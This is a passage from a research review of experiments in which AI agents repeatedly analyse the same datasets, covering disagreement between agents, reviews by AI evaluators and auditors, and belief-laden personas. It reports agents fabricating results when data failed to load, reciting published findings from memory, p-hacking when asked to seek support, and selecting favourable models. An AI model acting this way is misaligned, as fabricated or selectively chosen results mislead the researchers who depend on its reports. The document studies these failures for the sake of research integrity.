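These results need not contradict each other. If autocorrelation goes from −0.05 to −0.10, its signed value falls and its absolute value rises, but both changes mean that prices have moved further from a random walk. An agent that treats any fall in autocorrelation as a gain in efficiency would wrongly conclude that this market had become more efficient.

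The R² of 0.17 understates how much of the disagreement comes from identifiable choices, because it measures the effect of one fork at a time. When Gao and Xiao also split the autocorrelation agents by whether they used one-minute or five-minute returns, the four resulting groups had interquartile ranges between 0.02 and 0.34, so most of the apparent noise came from combinations of two choices.

Other parts of data preparation varied less. All 150 agents used only regular trading hours, and 85% left extreme values alone.

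### Different models, different habits

The choice of measure depended heavily on the model. Among Sonnet agents, 87% measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio. 80% of Opus agents measured volume in dollars, compared with half of Sonnet agents, and 86% of Opus agents fitted a trend to the logarithm of the quoted spread, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents. The distributions of the two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions. A researcher who switches models may therefore change the measure without realising it.

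Gao and Xiao also ran the first stage with 35 Codex agents, using two OpenAI models. Where the question left little room for interpretation, the Codex and Claude agents agreed closely. The median trend in the quoted spread was −6.2% a year for both, and the median for volatility was 2.9% for Codex and 3.1% for Claude. On volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares. Their interquartile range was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one Codex agent that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8%, close to the results of the Claude agents that did the same.

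A user who ran only Codex would have seen nearly all agents report that volume fell, while a user who ran only Opus would have seen a large majority report a rise. Nothing in the question favours shares over dollars, so the Codex agents' agreement came from a shared habit.

### Why review left the spread unchanged

In the second stage, each agent received ratings and written criticism from one Sonnet and one Opus evaluator. Between the first and second stages, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question.

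The changes moved estimates in different directions. On volume, 41% of agents moved their estimates toward the median and 40% moved them away. Across all six questions, 28% of estimates moved closer to the median and 36% moved further away. Each agent had received different criticism and made different changes. The evaluators' task was to find weaknesses in one report at a time, and a report that counts dollars can be excellent even if it doesn't establish whether dollars are the right unit.

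The interquartile range is also insensitive to changes in how many agents chose each measure. When estimates form two tight groups, it stays close to the gap between them as long as each group contains more than a quarter of the agents. A shift from 60% of agents using dollars to 70% would hardly have changed it. The balanced movement toward and away from the median is better evidence that review did not help.

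### Convergence by imitation

Reading the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Four of the five measured price impact from individual trades. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to this trade-level measure, and all 84 agents already using it kept it. The interquartile range fell from 10.3 to 2.1 for price impact and from 0.43 to 0.008 for the quoted spread.

Gao and Xiao report that the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but only within groups of agents whose measures converged. Across all agents, it fell on three questions, stayed the same for volume and grew on the other two. On market efficiency, one of the two where it grew, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio after seeing it in the top reports. Some kept the sign of its deviation from 1 and found a rise of about 5.5% a year, while others took the absolute value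 and found almost no trend. The interquartile range more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.7.

The strongest evidence of imitation comes from volume. Of the top reports, two measured it in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 ended with shares. Of the 60 that had started with shares, 41 ended with dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Agents switched in both directions, but if the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switches should have been toward it.

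Fewer agents ended with the measure they started with than random copying would predict, though Gao and Xiao call this a near-random reshuffle. An agent that copied one of the five reports at random would have had a 40% chance of doing so, but only 4% of the dollar agents and 17% of the share agents did. The agents seem to have favored approaches that differed from their own, perhaps because the instructions asked for "another revised version". A control group that could leave its report unchanged would help to separate imitation from pressure to revise.

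Another weakness is that AI evaluators picked the top reports, so the agents may have converged on the evaluators' preferences. In the first stage, the evaluators tended to give higher ratings to reports that counted dollars.

### AI and human choices on the original task

All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight trend line. In the human project, 58% of teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao warn that their instruction sheet may explain part of this gap, because it asked for an average change per year and a test against no change, which favours a trend line. Their data and most of their questions also differed from those in the human project.

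Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, made a closer comparison. They had GPT-5.2 attempt the original human task, #fincap, 158 times. The task used 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. The model received the same project materials as the human teams, and none of its runs averaged relative changes. The shared wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

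Some AI models do use this approach. When Huang and colleagues pooled GPT-5.2 with three older OpenAI models, 169 of 620 runs averaged relative changes when testing market efficiency. None of the 169 were GPT-5.2 runs, so the rate among the older models was about 37%. Huang and colleagues describe the older models' choices as qualitatively similar to GPT-5.2's, but on this choice the older models were closer to the human teams than to GPT-5.2.

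The models cleaned the data more uniformly. For market efficiency, 34% of human teams removed or capped extreme values, and none of the 620 AI runs did. About a quarter of the human teams removed trades around the market's opening and close, and one AI run did.

This may partly be because a confidentiality agreement kept GPT-5.2 from seeing the full data. It wrote a script from a description of the columns and a few sample rows, and got back error messages when the script failed on a local computer, so it had little chance of noticing a strange value. But the Claude agents could look at their data, and most of them left extreme values alone too. The records of the choices also differ in quality, since the human teams described their own choices in a survey while a language model identified the AI choices from code.

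The AI estimates were usually closer together than the human ones. For market efficiency, the interquartile range was 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for the human teams. The human results also included some implausible extremes. The largest was a change of 74,491% a year, compared with 213% for GPT-5.2.

Huang and colleagues trace much of the wider human spread to teams that averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year, which ignores compounding. A measure that doubles every quarter has four rises of 100%, which add up to 400%, but it ends the year 1,500% higher. GPT-5.2 avoided this bias by not using relative changes, so a narrower spread can come from better practice as well as from a lack of imagination. Huang and colleagues define any systematic departure from the human results as an "AI error", but they accept that avoiding this bias is an improvement.

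### Ten runs with identical settings

In the SPY experiment, most of the disagreement came from questions that allowed several answers, but detailed instructions do not guarantee matching results. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a routine task using 3,718 records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, mark reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments.

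Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a setting of zero should make its output as predictable as possible. Even at zero, attempts with identical settings sometimes produced different results.

The differences arose mostly in data preparation, where details of the scripts changed which observations entered the final model. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Scripts identified reappointments by sorting the records and marking every appearance of the same person in the same job after the first, so the order of tied records could change which one counted as first. Scripts also differed in whether they kept the records that did not name an organization, about 1.5% of the total.

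The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. In most attempts the relationship was not statistically significant, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few attempts would have supported the opposite conclusion. The study covers one task and one dataset, and the models wrote their code without seeing any output. An agent that could inspect its intermediate results might have caught some of the differences.

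### What agreement among agents can show

As with the eye data, agents that share a model may also share a mistake. The fall in the quoted spread is better supported because agents running two companies' models found it separately, although the definition in the instructions made disagreement unlikely. The raw data also show the fall, which is better evidence than another hundred agents would be. The average spread fell from about 0.49 hundredths of a percent of the price in 2015 to 0.28 in 2024, or roughly 6% a year.

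Agreement among agents does not show that a result would hold under an option they did not try. In the first stage, the agents largely agreed that volatility had risen by about 3.1% a year. Only 1% had adjusted separately for 2020 and 2022 to keep those years from affecting the trend. After seeing this adjustment in the top reports, 96% adopted it, and their estimates fell to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether they used logarithms. Whether or not the adjustment is right, the new estimates differed from the old ones by several times the original spread.

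Disagreement among agents is often more useful than agreement, because it can reveal an analysis choice that the person asking the question had missed. Gao and Xiao suggest running a group of agents before a study begins and clarifying the question if they disagree. They also conjecture that the spread among agents is a lower bound on the spread among human analysts. The #fincap results count against that conjecture as a general rule. On the question of how many client trades used market orders, GPT-5.2's estimates had an interquartile range of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the human teams.

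Running more agents is also an inefficient way to find forks, because most agents repeat choices that others have already made. So Gao and Xiao next built a framework in which one agent lists the options directly.

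## Five thousand agent analyses under different instructions

Many agents in the SPY experiment disagreed because they were answering different questions. For example, some measured trading in shares and others in dollars. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed much of this ambiguity by telling agents which quantity to estimate. They varied the rest of the instructions, giving some agents a belief about the hypothesis and asking others to find support for it. Across 4,946 runs, agents still reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and the instructions strongly affected which conclusion they reached.

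The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Each agent could run Python, use a command line and edit files, for up to 250 messages or 60 minutes. It decided how to clean the data, handle missing values, transform variables and choose covariates (the other variables the analysis adjusts for). It then submitted its code, a report and a verdict on whether the analysis as a whole supported the hypothesis. An inconclusive result counted as "not supported".

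Bertran and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 to add random variation, so some of the disagreement is by design. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Three questions with a fixed estimand

The agents worked on three datasets. One was the soccer data that 29 human teams had analysed. Another came from a randomised trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The third combined the American National Election Studies voter surveys from 1948 to 2020.

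| Dataset | Hypothesis | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer referees | Players with dark skin get more red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card, in percentage points |
| Trial of AI coding tools | Access to AI makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average task times with and without AI, allowing for differences between developers |
| Election surveys | People who watch more national TV news have policy positions closer to their stated ideology | Change in the mismatch between ideology and positions as viewing rises, with both in standard deviations |

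Fixing the estimand, the quantity each agent has to estimate, makes the answers comparable. Suppose players with dark skin get a red card in 4 of every 1,000 games and players with light skin in 3. One analyst could report this gap as a difference of 0.1 percentage points and another as an odds ratio of 1.33. If each agent could choose its own estimand, some of the apparent disagreement would come from reporting the same result in different ways.

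The drawback is that agents explore fewer of the defensible analyses. A human team given only the hypothesis would also have to decide what to estimate, so results would probably vary more with a loosely worded question than they did in this experiment.

The models also already knew more about some datasets than others. In early tests, agents often gave the published conclusion of the soccer study before looking at the data. The coding trial was too recent for the models to have seen much about it, and Bertran and colleagues reversed the direction of its hypothesis. The models were unlikely to know an answer to the election question, so disagreement on it is especially informative. Estimates for that question ranged from negative to positive, even among the runs that passed a quality check.

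### What the estimand leaves open

An agent that knows exactly what to report must still prepare the data, and ordinary choices in doing so can reverse the answer. The coding trial used the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. Very long tasks influence it less than they influence an ordinary average, but they can still change the result a lot.

For example, suppose a developer spends 80 minutes on each of four tasks with AI, and 60, 60, 60 and 480 minutes on four tasks without it. The geometric means are 80 and about 101 minutes, so tasks with AI appear to take 21% less time. If the agent drops the 480-minute task as an outlier, the mean without AI falls to 60 minutes and tasks with AI appear to take 33% longer. The agent has followed the instructions about the estimand in both cases.

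Agents also differed in how they treated zeros. A geometric mean is normally calculated from logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so an agent has to drop the task or add a small constant to every time. Suppose four tasks take 60, 60, 60 and 0 minutes. Dropping the zero gives a mean of 60. Adding one minute to each time, and subtracting it again at the end, gives about 21. Using a hundredth of a minute instead gives about 7. Many analysts would consider the constant a technical detail and might not mention it.

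In the election surveys, agents had to construct measures of ideology and policy positions, and decide which survey years to combine and whether to use survey weights. Weights give more influence to people from groups that the survey under-represents, which can change the estimate and usually makes it less precise. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 800 equally weighted respondents, by a standard approximation. Its confidence interval is about 12% wider than if all 1,000 had equal weights.

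For the soccer data, the agents' main choices were which model to use and whether to cluster its standard errors by player. Some agents used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, while others fitted a straight line to the probability of a red card. Clustering accounts for the dependence between records of the same player.

When the variable of interest is the same in all of a player's records, as skin tone is, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per player and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 records per player and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises by 41%. An estimate that was twice its standard error, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02, would now have a p-value of 0.08. An agent that relies on the 5% threshold would reverse its verdict even though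 the estimate has not changed.

### Supplying one team's method

Instructions can also specify the method. Bertran and colleagues ran what they call a stress test, in which they gave agents the documented specification of Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the soccer study. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason, and had to fill in whatever the team's report did not cover.

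The agents' estimates clustered around the original one. The remaining variation reflected choices the agents made where the report gave no instructions, much like the undocumented sample rules in the immigration study. A detailed method, even one with gaps, therefore seems to remove much of the disagreement.

However, this clustering is not evidence that Pope and Pope chose the best method. Agents given another team's specification might have clustered around a different number, since the human teams' estimates varied widely. The soccer study is also so well known that some agents may have recognised the result they were supposed to get.

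### Five sets of instructions

In the main experiment, each agent received one of five personas. The neutral version only described the task. The negative version presented the hypothesis as implausible and the positive version as plausible, but neither asked for a particular result. The positive version also added some pressure by describing the analysis as work for a planned journal submission.

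The other two versions told the agent to look for support for the hypothesis. Under the confirmation-seeking persona, the agent was to search widely for specifications that favoured the hypothesis, while staying within conventional practice and documenting its choices. The strong version of this persona openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a sufficiently low p-value. The data, hypothesis and estimand were the same in all five versions.

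Besides changing the agent's goal, the confirmation-seeking personas replaced the neutral instructions entirely and recommended particular techniques, including routine-looking ways to trim or transform the data. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a detailed request for favourable results. A user who only mentions hoping for a positive finding might have a smaller effect.

### An auditor for the whole run

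A researcher cannot easily read thousands of analyses, so Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor screen them. In early tests, a configuration error had kept some agents from opening the data files, but they still wrote confident reports with invented results. In the soccer task, some agents reported the published findings from memory. Both kinds of report could look normal, which made screening necessary.

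The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the full trace of each run, including the commands, their outputs, the code and the final report, so it could check whether a number in the report had come from an actual calculation. If it could not find the claimed results, it was instructed to give the run zero on every score.

The auditor scored each run from 0 to 10 on several aspects of quality. The paper puts the number at 13, although its appendix lists 12. They covered:

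- whether the agent estimated the right quantity and built the variables correctly
- whether the methods suited the data and the study design, including any survey weights or clusters
- whether the agent reported uncertainty, checked its assumptions and tested alternatives
- whether the report was complete, clear and reproducible, with a conclusion that followed from the estimate.

The auditor also gave each run an overall verdict of compliant, minor issues, major issues or noncompliant. A run passed if its verdict was compliant or minor issues and it reported an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a conclusion. A run could pass regardless of its conclusion or the direction or size of its result.

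In total, 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed, or 67%. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

| Model | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
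| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The 67% depends on how many runs each persona contributed, so it is not a general success rate for analysis agents. With neutral instructions, 77% of runs passed. Giving the agents a belief in either direction hardly changed this figure, but more than half of the runs failed when the agents were told to look for support.

The increase was much larger for some models than for others. Sonnet's failure rate rose from 5% with neutral instructions to 48% with the strong confirmation-seeking persona, while Haiku's rose only from 29% to 32%. Haiku may have made less effort to find support, or the auditor may have missed more of its attempts.

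Runs could fail the audit for reasons other than p-hacking. Bertran and colleagues attribute the Qwen failures largely to reports that broke off early and to basic errors such as using the wrong variable. An instruction to try many specifications makes a run longer and more complicated, which could by itself cause such failures. But according to the auditor's comments, failed runs also more often involved specification searches, exaggerated conclusions or the wrong estimand. Among the failed runs, searches after seeing the results and sample restrictions that changed the estimate were much more common with the confirmation-seeking personas.

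### Stating a belief and asking for support

Even among the runs that passed, agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those with the negative persona. The gap was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the coding trial, with the soccer data in between. When support is averaged across models, the paper reports a swing of up to 47 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the results are combined.

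A belief alone had much less effect. When Bertran and colleagues compared p-values, the two confirmation-seeking personas differed clearly from the other three. The difference of 34 to 66 points is between agents that doubted the hypothesis and agents that were ordered to support it. The orders appear to account for most of that difference, so it should not be read as the effect of optimism or scepticism.

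*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, the immigration study with 73 human teams, also found that the teams' beliefs, attitudes and expertise explained little about their results. The agent experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because the agents were assigned beliefs at random, whereas the human teams came with their own. But a sentence in an agent's instructions may be a poor substitute for a researcher's long-held conviction. A belief could also matter more when an agent has many rounds of search in which to act on it.

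The agents asked for support got there by different routes in each dataset:

- In the coding trial, they removed outliers much more often than the sceptical agents did. As in the example with the 480-minute task, this can make a harmful effect of AI look larger.
- In the election surveys, they tended to use simpler models without weights, while the sceptical agents mostly used weights.
- In the soccer data, the sceptical agents frequently clustered standard errors by player, while the others used methods that made the estimates look more precise.

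An analyst could defend most of these choices individually. The sceptical agents' choices were not neutral either, and some may have made a real effect harder to detect. Agents that drop outliers may also choose different covariates, so measuring the effect of any one choice would require rerunning the same scripts with only that choice changed.

The p-values shifted in the coding trial and the soccer data, but Bertran and colleagues do not report a similar shift for the election surveys, where the gap in support was still 34 points. Some agents may have found similar evidence and described it differently, as Claude Code did in the immigration experiment.

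The p-value comparison may be flawed. Bertran and colleagues converted two-sided p-values into one-sided ones, which halves the value when the estimate points in the predicted direction. But the confirmation-seeking instructions already favoured one-sided tests. If any agents given those instructions reported a one-sided p-value, the conversion would have halved it again and made the persona's effect look larger. The conversion does not affect the gap in verdicts.

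### Requests that agents refused

Agents sometimes refuse a request for a particular result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave the two agents data from published political science studies that had found little or no effect. In the instructions, they varied the framing of the research and the pressure to find a significant result. The agents' estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary pressure, and both agents refused direct requests to p-hack, but some other framings led them to search for more favourable results.

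This helps explain why experiments on the same problem can seem to disagree. An agent may recognise a blunt request as misconduct but treat a similar search as legitimate when the instructions give a scientific purpose for it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would respond to the same request worded differently. The experiments also used different models and products, so wording is probably not the only reason their results differ.

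### What can pass the audit

The auditor reduced the effect of the personas but did not eliminate it. The difference in p-values was larger before Bertran and colleagues removed the runs that failed its review, which suggests that the auditor caught some of the more aggressive choices. It could not catch them all, because many favourable choices are also defensible. If an agent removes outliers by a common rule and explains why, a reviewer who looks only at that run has little reason to object. Only a comparison of many runs shows that agents asked to find support use the rule much more often.

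The auditor's instructions also described it as a reviewer for a leading journal, and it gave credit for diagnostics, alternative analyses and the use of survey weights. Researchers disagree about some of these standards. For instance, an analyst who already adjusts for the characteristics behind the weights might reasonably leave the weights out. A different reviewer could have passed a different set of runs and so produced a different spread of results. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on such standards, and they leave open how to evaluate AI auditors.

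Another weakness is that Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, although the paper describes the auditor as distinct from the analyst models. Sonnet's runs failed the audit least often, at 18% overall compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may simply have been the best analyst, or it may have favoured work that resembled its own. It rejected almost half of its own runs under the strong confirmation-seeking persona, so it was not always lenient. Scoring the same runs with a model from another company would help show which explanation is right.

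Two of the researchers read a sample of runs and found no major disagreements with the auditor that would change the paper's conclusions. This is reassuring about the broad pattern, but the auditor did not consistently notice when an agent confused the direction of the hypothesis, which happened in fewer than 1% of analyses. The direction was easy to confuse in the election question because a closer match between ideology and positions means a smaller mismatch, so a negative coefficient supports the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a simple program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction, an approach that is more reliable than an AI reviewer when the rule is this clear.

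A single verdict on a run also shows little about which choices shaped its result. Bertran and colleagues therefore built a codebook for each dataset and extracted the choices separately. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) later extended this by auditing analyses fork by fork.

Auditing individual runs cannot detect selective reporting by the person who ordered them. Suppose 20% of valid runs under neutral instructions support a hypothesis. A user who starts ten independent runs has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one that supports it. The user can publish that run with its complete trace, which will show that the agent did nothing wrong. Readers would have to know about the other nine runs to judge the result.

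Bertran and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of results instead of a single analysis. This would make it harder to hide the nine unfavourable runs, and it would show which choices went with which conclusions. Bertran's team sees large sets of agent runs as a cheap alternative to many-analyst studies. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, also found that agents capture much of the analytical variation among human researchers.

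But someone still has to choose the models and instructions that produce the distribution. If sceptical agents support a hypothesis in 10% of runs and confirmation-seeking agents in 76%, a set of runs that is 90% sceptical and 10% confirmation-seeking gives 17% support. Reversing the proportions gives 69%. Neither figure is the probability that the hypothesis is true, and readers can interpret them only if the report states the number of runs, the models used and the instructions given.

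## Logging every model an agent tries

Published analyses seldom mention the models that the analyst tried and dropped. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 1,253 models from 71 of the human teams in the immigration project. They found that researchers who favoured looser immigration laws reported more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare. But they had no record of which other models the teams had tried, or why the teams had discarded them.

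An agent can save every model it fits. Miao and colleagues based *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* on such a log. They used it to see when agents with opposing beliefs began to get different results, and then to measure how unusual a published human result is.

### A hundred models and one headline

The experiment covered four questions. For each one, Miao and colleagues wrote two personas with opposing beliefs.

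| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare programmes? | About 152,000 respondents to the ISSP, 1985–2016 | Wants tougher or looser immigration laws |
| Does coffee affect health? | Adults in a US national health survey, 2013–2023 | Against or in favour of coffee |
| Is social media linked to teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high school students, 2019–2023 | Believes in the harm or doubts it |
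| Are gut bacteria linked to body mass index? | 5,912 participants in the American Gut Project | Believes in the link or doubts it |

The anti-immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration persona held the opposite views. With both personas, the agent was encouraged to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible and important, then told to analyse the data rigorously. It was not asked for a particular result.

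Twenty agents worked with each persona on each question, for a total of 160 runs, all using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each run had ten rounds, and in each round the agent fitted ten specifications and saved the results. Before each new round, it explained what it would change and why. The instructions required it to vary the outcome, the main explanatory variable, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, variable construction and the controls.

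After the tenth round, the agent chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. It also wrote an uncommented script that reproduced only this model. Anyone who ran the script would get exactly the reported number but learn nothing about the other 99 models, so a reproducible script doesn't protect against selective reporting.

Because the instructions required a wide search, the experiment doesn't show how much an agent searches without such instructions. The agent also wrote the files that make up the log, so it could in principle fit 30 models in a round and save only ten. A careful check would compare the saved results with the trace.

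### Exploration and selection

An agent can reach a result that suits its belief by trying models that tend to produce such results, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, or by picking a favourable result from those it already has, which they call selection. Readers can distinguish the two using a complete log of the models the agent tried, but not from the final report alone.

Miao and colleagues averaged the estimates in each round for each persona and measured the gap between the two sides. They attributed the gap's growth from round 1 to round 10 to exploration, and any further growth from the round 10 average to the reported results to selection. For example, if the gap were 0 in round 1, 0.6 percentage points in round 10 and 1.4 points in the reported results, exploration would account for 0.6 points and selection for 0.8.

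In the experiment, the gap was close to zero in round 1 and grew as the agents revised their models. The results they reported leaned further toward their beliefs than their average result in round 10 did. So the agents began with similar analyses, and their beliefs mainly affected what they did after seeing results.

In the log, two agents with opposing personas interpreted the same negative estimate differently. An agent that expects a negative effect may treat the estimate as a finding to refine, while one that expects a positive effect may suspect a poor measure and try another. Either response can be reasonable, but they lead to different models in the next round. Gelman and Loken described this problem, which can occur up to nine times in a single run.

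The split between exploration and selection is approximate because an agent could choose its main finding from any round. If an agent tries a favourable model in round 4 and later abandons it, that model counts as selection, although exploration produced it. For the questions on social media and gut bacteria, where the two sides disagree about whether a link exists, Miao and colleagues compared the absolute sizes of the estimates.

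They also repeated the immigration experiment with three changes, one at a time. In one version, they shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removes any systematic link between immigration and attitudes. The gap remained. With so few combinations, some measures will correlate with some outcomes by chance, and an agent that tries 100 models can find accidental patterns in either direction. The agents' beliefs could therefore produce opposing findings even when there was no real effect.

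In the second version, every agent had to report the effect of the immigrant share of the population on a combined score of welfare support. The gap again remained, so it did not depend on agents choosing different measures of immigration or welfare. The third version replaced Claude Code with Codex, running GPT-5.4, and also produced a gap.

### Reports that pass review

An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Miao and colleagues chose it so that no model would grade its own work. It failed an analysis only if it found an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

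Before this review, however, another agent had checked each script and fixed faulty standard errors and other major mistakes. The 86% pass rate therefore applies to the corrected scripts, and the agents' original work may have been worse.

Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reported analyses, ten from each question. Three experts rated each analysis, and a majority of them passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. With a sample this small, the true pass rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 88%.

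The experts often disagreed with one another, which makes the majority verdict hard to interpret. If three reviewers each passed 70% of analyses at random, without reading them, at least two would pass a given analysis 78% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³). The experts did read the analyses, but the majority figure alone does not show that they agreed on which ones were sound.

The reviewers also read only a structured summary of the outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors, so they could not have noticed a decision that the summary left out. They were not asked how the agent had arrived at the model, and they were told that a different defensible choice was not a mistake. A sound model that the agent chose because of the result it gave could therefore still pass.

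### A disputed human benchmark

Miao and colleagues report that, on the immigration question, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap in effect estimates between human teams with opposing ideologies. The figure depends on how the researchers sorted the human teams, labelling a team anti-immigration if it believed that immigration reduces support for welfare and pro-immigration if it did not.

Believing that immigration has a certain effect is different from wanting less of it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found a correlation of −0.08 between the two, which is practically zero. With both in the same regression, the belief had no significant effect on the estimates. They classified teams by attitude to immigration law and counted only nine anti-immigration teams, with 134 models. Miao and colleagues attribute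 516 models to anti-immigration teams, so at least 382 of these came from teams that Borjas and Breznau classify as moderate or pro-immigration.

The personas, by contrast, combined the attitude and the belief. The 72% therefore compares agents that had both with people sorted by only one.

Researchers dispute whether the gap between teams with different attitudes exists. The organisers of the original project concluded in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* that the teams' characteristics explained little. Borjas and Breznau reply that this analysis held the teams' modelling choices constant, which would hide any effect of ideology that works through those choices. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, they estimate a gap of 8.5 percentage points in the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share, compared with 3.3 points in the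 unadjusted averages.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, attribute the result to how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. Four teams were each alone in their category, so the adjustment for discipline fits each team's average exactly and the team no longer contributes to the estimated effect of ideology. These teams supplied 80 estimates that ran against the hypothesis, and the effect stops being significant once those estimates count toward it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to change their conclusions.

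Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found a significant effect of ideology, at the 10% level, in 88% of them. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The two teams disagree about which specifications to include, and running more of them cannot resolve that. Until the disagreement is resolved, the 72% figure is weak evidence that agents imitate human bias. The evidence that a persona changes an agent's own results does not depend on that figure.

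### Stocks, flows and countries

To map the possible answers to the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added 20 agents with a neutral persona. The 60 agents logged about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 survived checks and review. In 71% of these, immigration was associated with less support for welfare. The median effect was small, with support falling by 0.17 percentage points for each one-point rise in the immigrant share.

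The choice of immigration measure had the largest influence on the sign of the estimate. A stock measure is the share of residents born abroad, while a flow measure is net migration over a period. A country can have a large immigrant population and few new arrivals, or the reverse. After adjustment for other choices, using a stock measure multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using a flow measure multiplied them by 5.3.

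The treatment of countries mattered less, but it is easier to see why it can reverse the sign. Take two invented countries:

| | Immigrant share | Support for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first survey | 5% | 70% |
| Country A, second survey | 10% | 68% |
| Country B, first survey | 15% | 80% |
| Country B, second survey | 20% | 78% |

A single line fitted to all four points shows support rising by 0.72 points for each extra point of immigration, because the country with more immigrants also has more support. Within each country, support falls by 0.4 points for each extra point. A model with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, estimates this within-country slope. In the agents' models, pooling all countries multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 1.4, and adding country fixed effects multiplied them by 0.75.

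The agents' choices matched their beliefs. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock measure. Borjas and Breznau report a difference in the same direction among the human teams, with a stock measure used in 58% of the models from anti-immigration teams and 50% of those from pro-immigration teams. The pro-immigration teams therefore had 0.72 times the odds of using a stock measure, though there were only nine anti-immigration teams.

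No single choice determined the sign. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it from a description of the specification. Given one positive and one negative specification, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may be too high, because individual specifications were split at random between training and testing. One agent's models are often near copies of each other, so the classifier could have trained on close relatives of the models in its test. Borjas and Breznau also found that combinations of choices mattered in the human data. Five choices, including whether to use stock or flow and which countries to cover, accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams.

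The stock of immigrants and the flow of new arrivals are also different estimands. Engzell (2023) argues in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, a comment on the human project, that the teams tested several hypotheses because they could choose between two kinds of immigration measure and six areas of policy. A large immigrant population could reduce support for public housing while new arrivals leave support for pensions unchanged. A positive and a negative estimate in the agents' log may therefore both be right, like the opposite trends in dollars and shares in the stock market experiment.

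### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the results that other acceptable specifications might have given on the same data. It is a companion to the p-value, which is based on the results that the same analysis might have given on other data.

Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of a specification drawn at random from the acceptable ones. The m-value is

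m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

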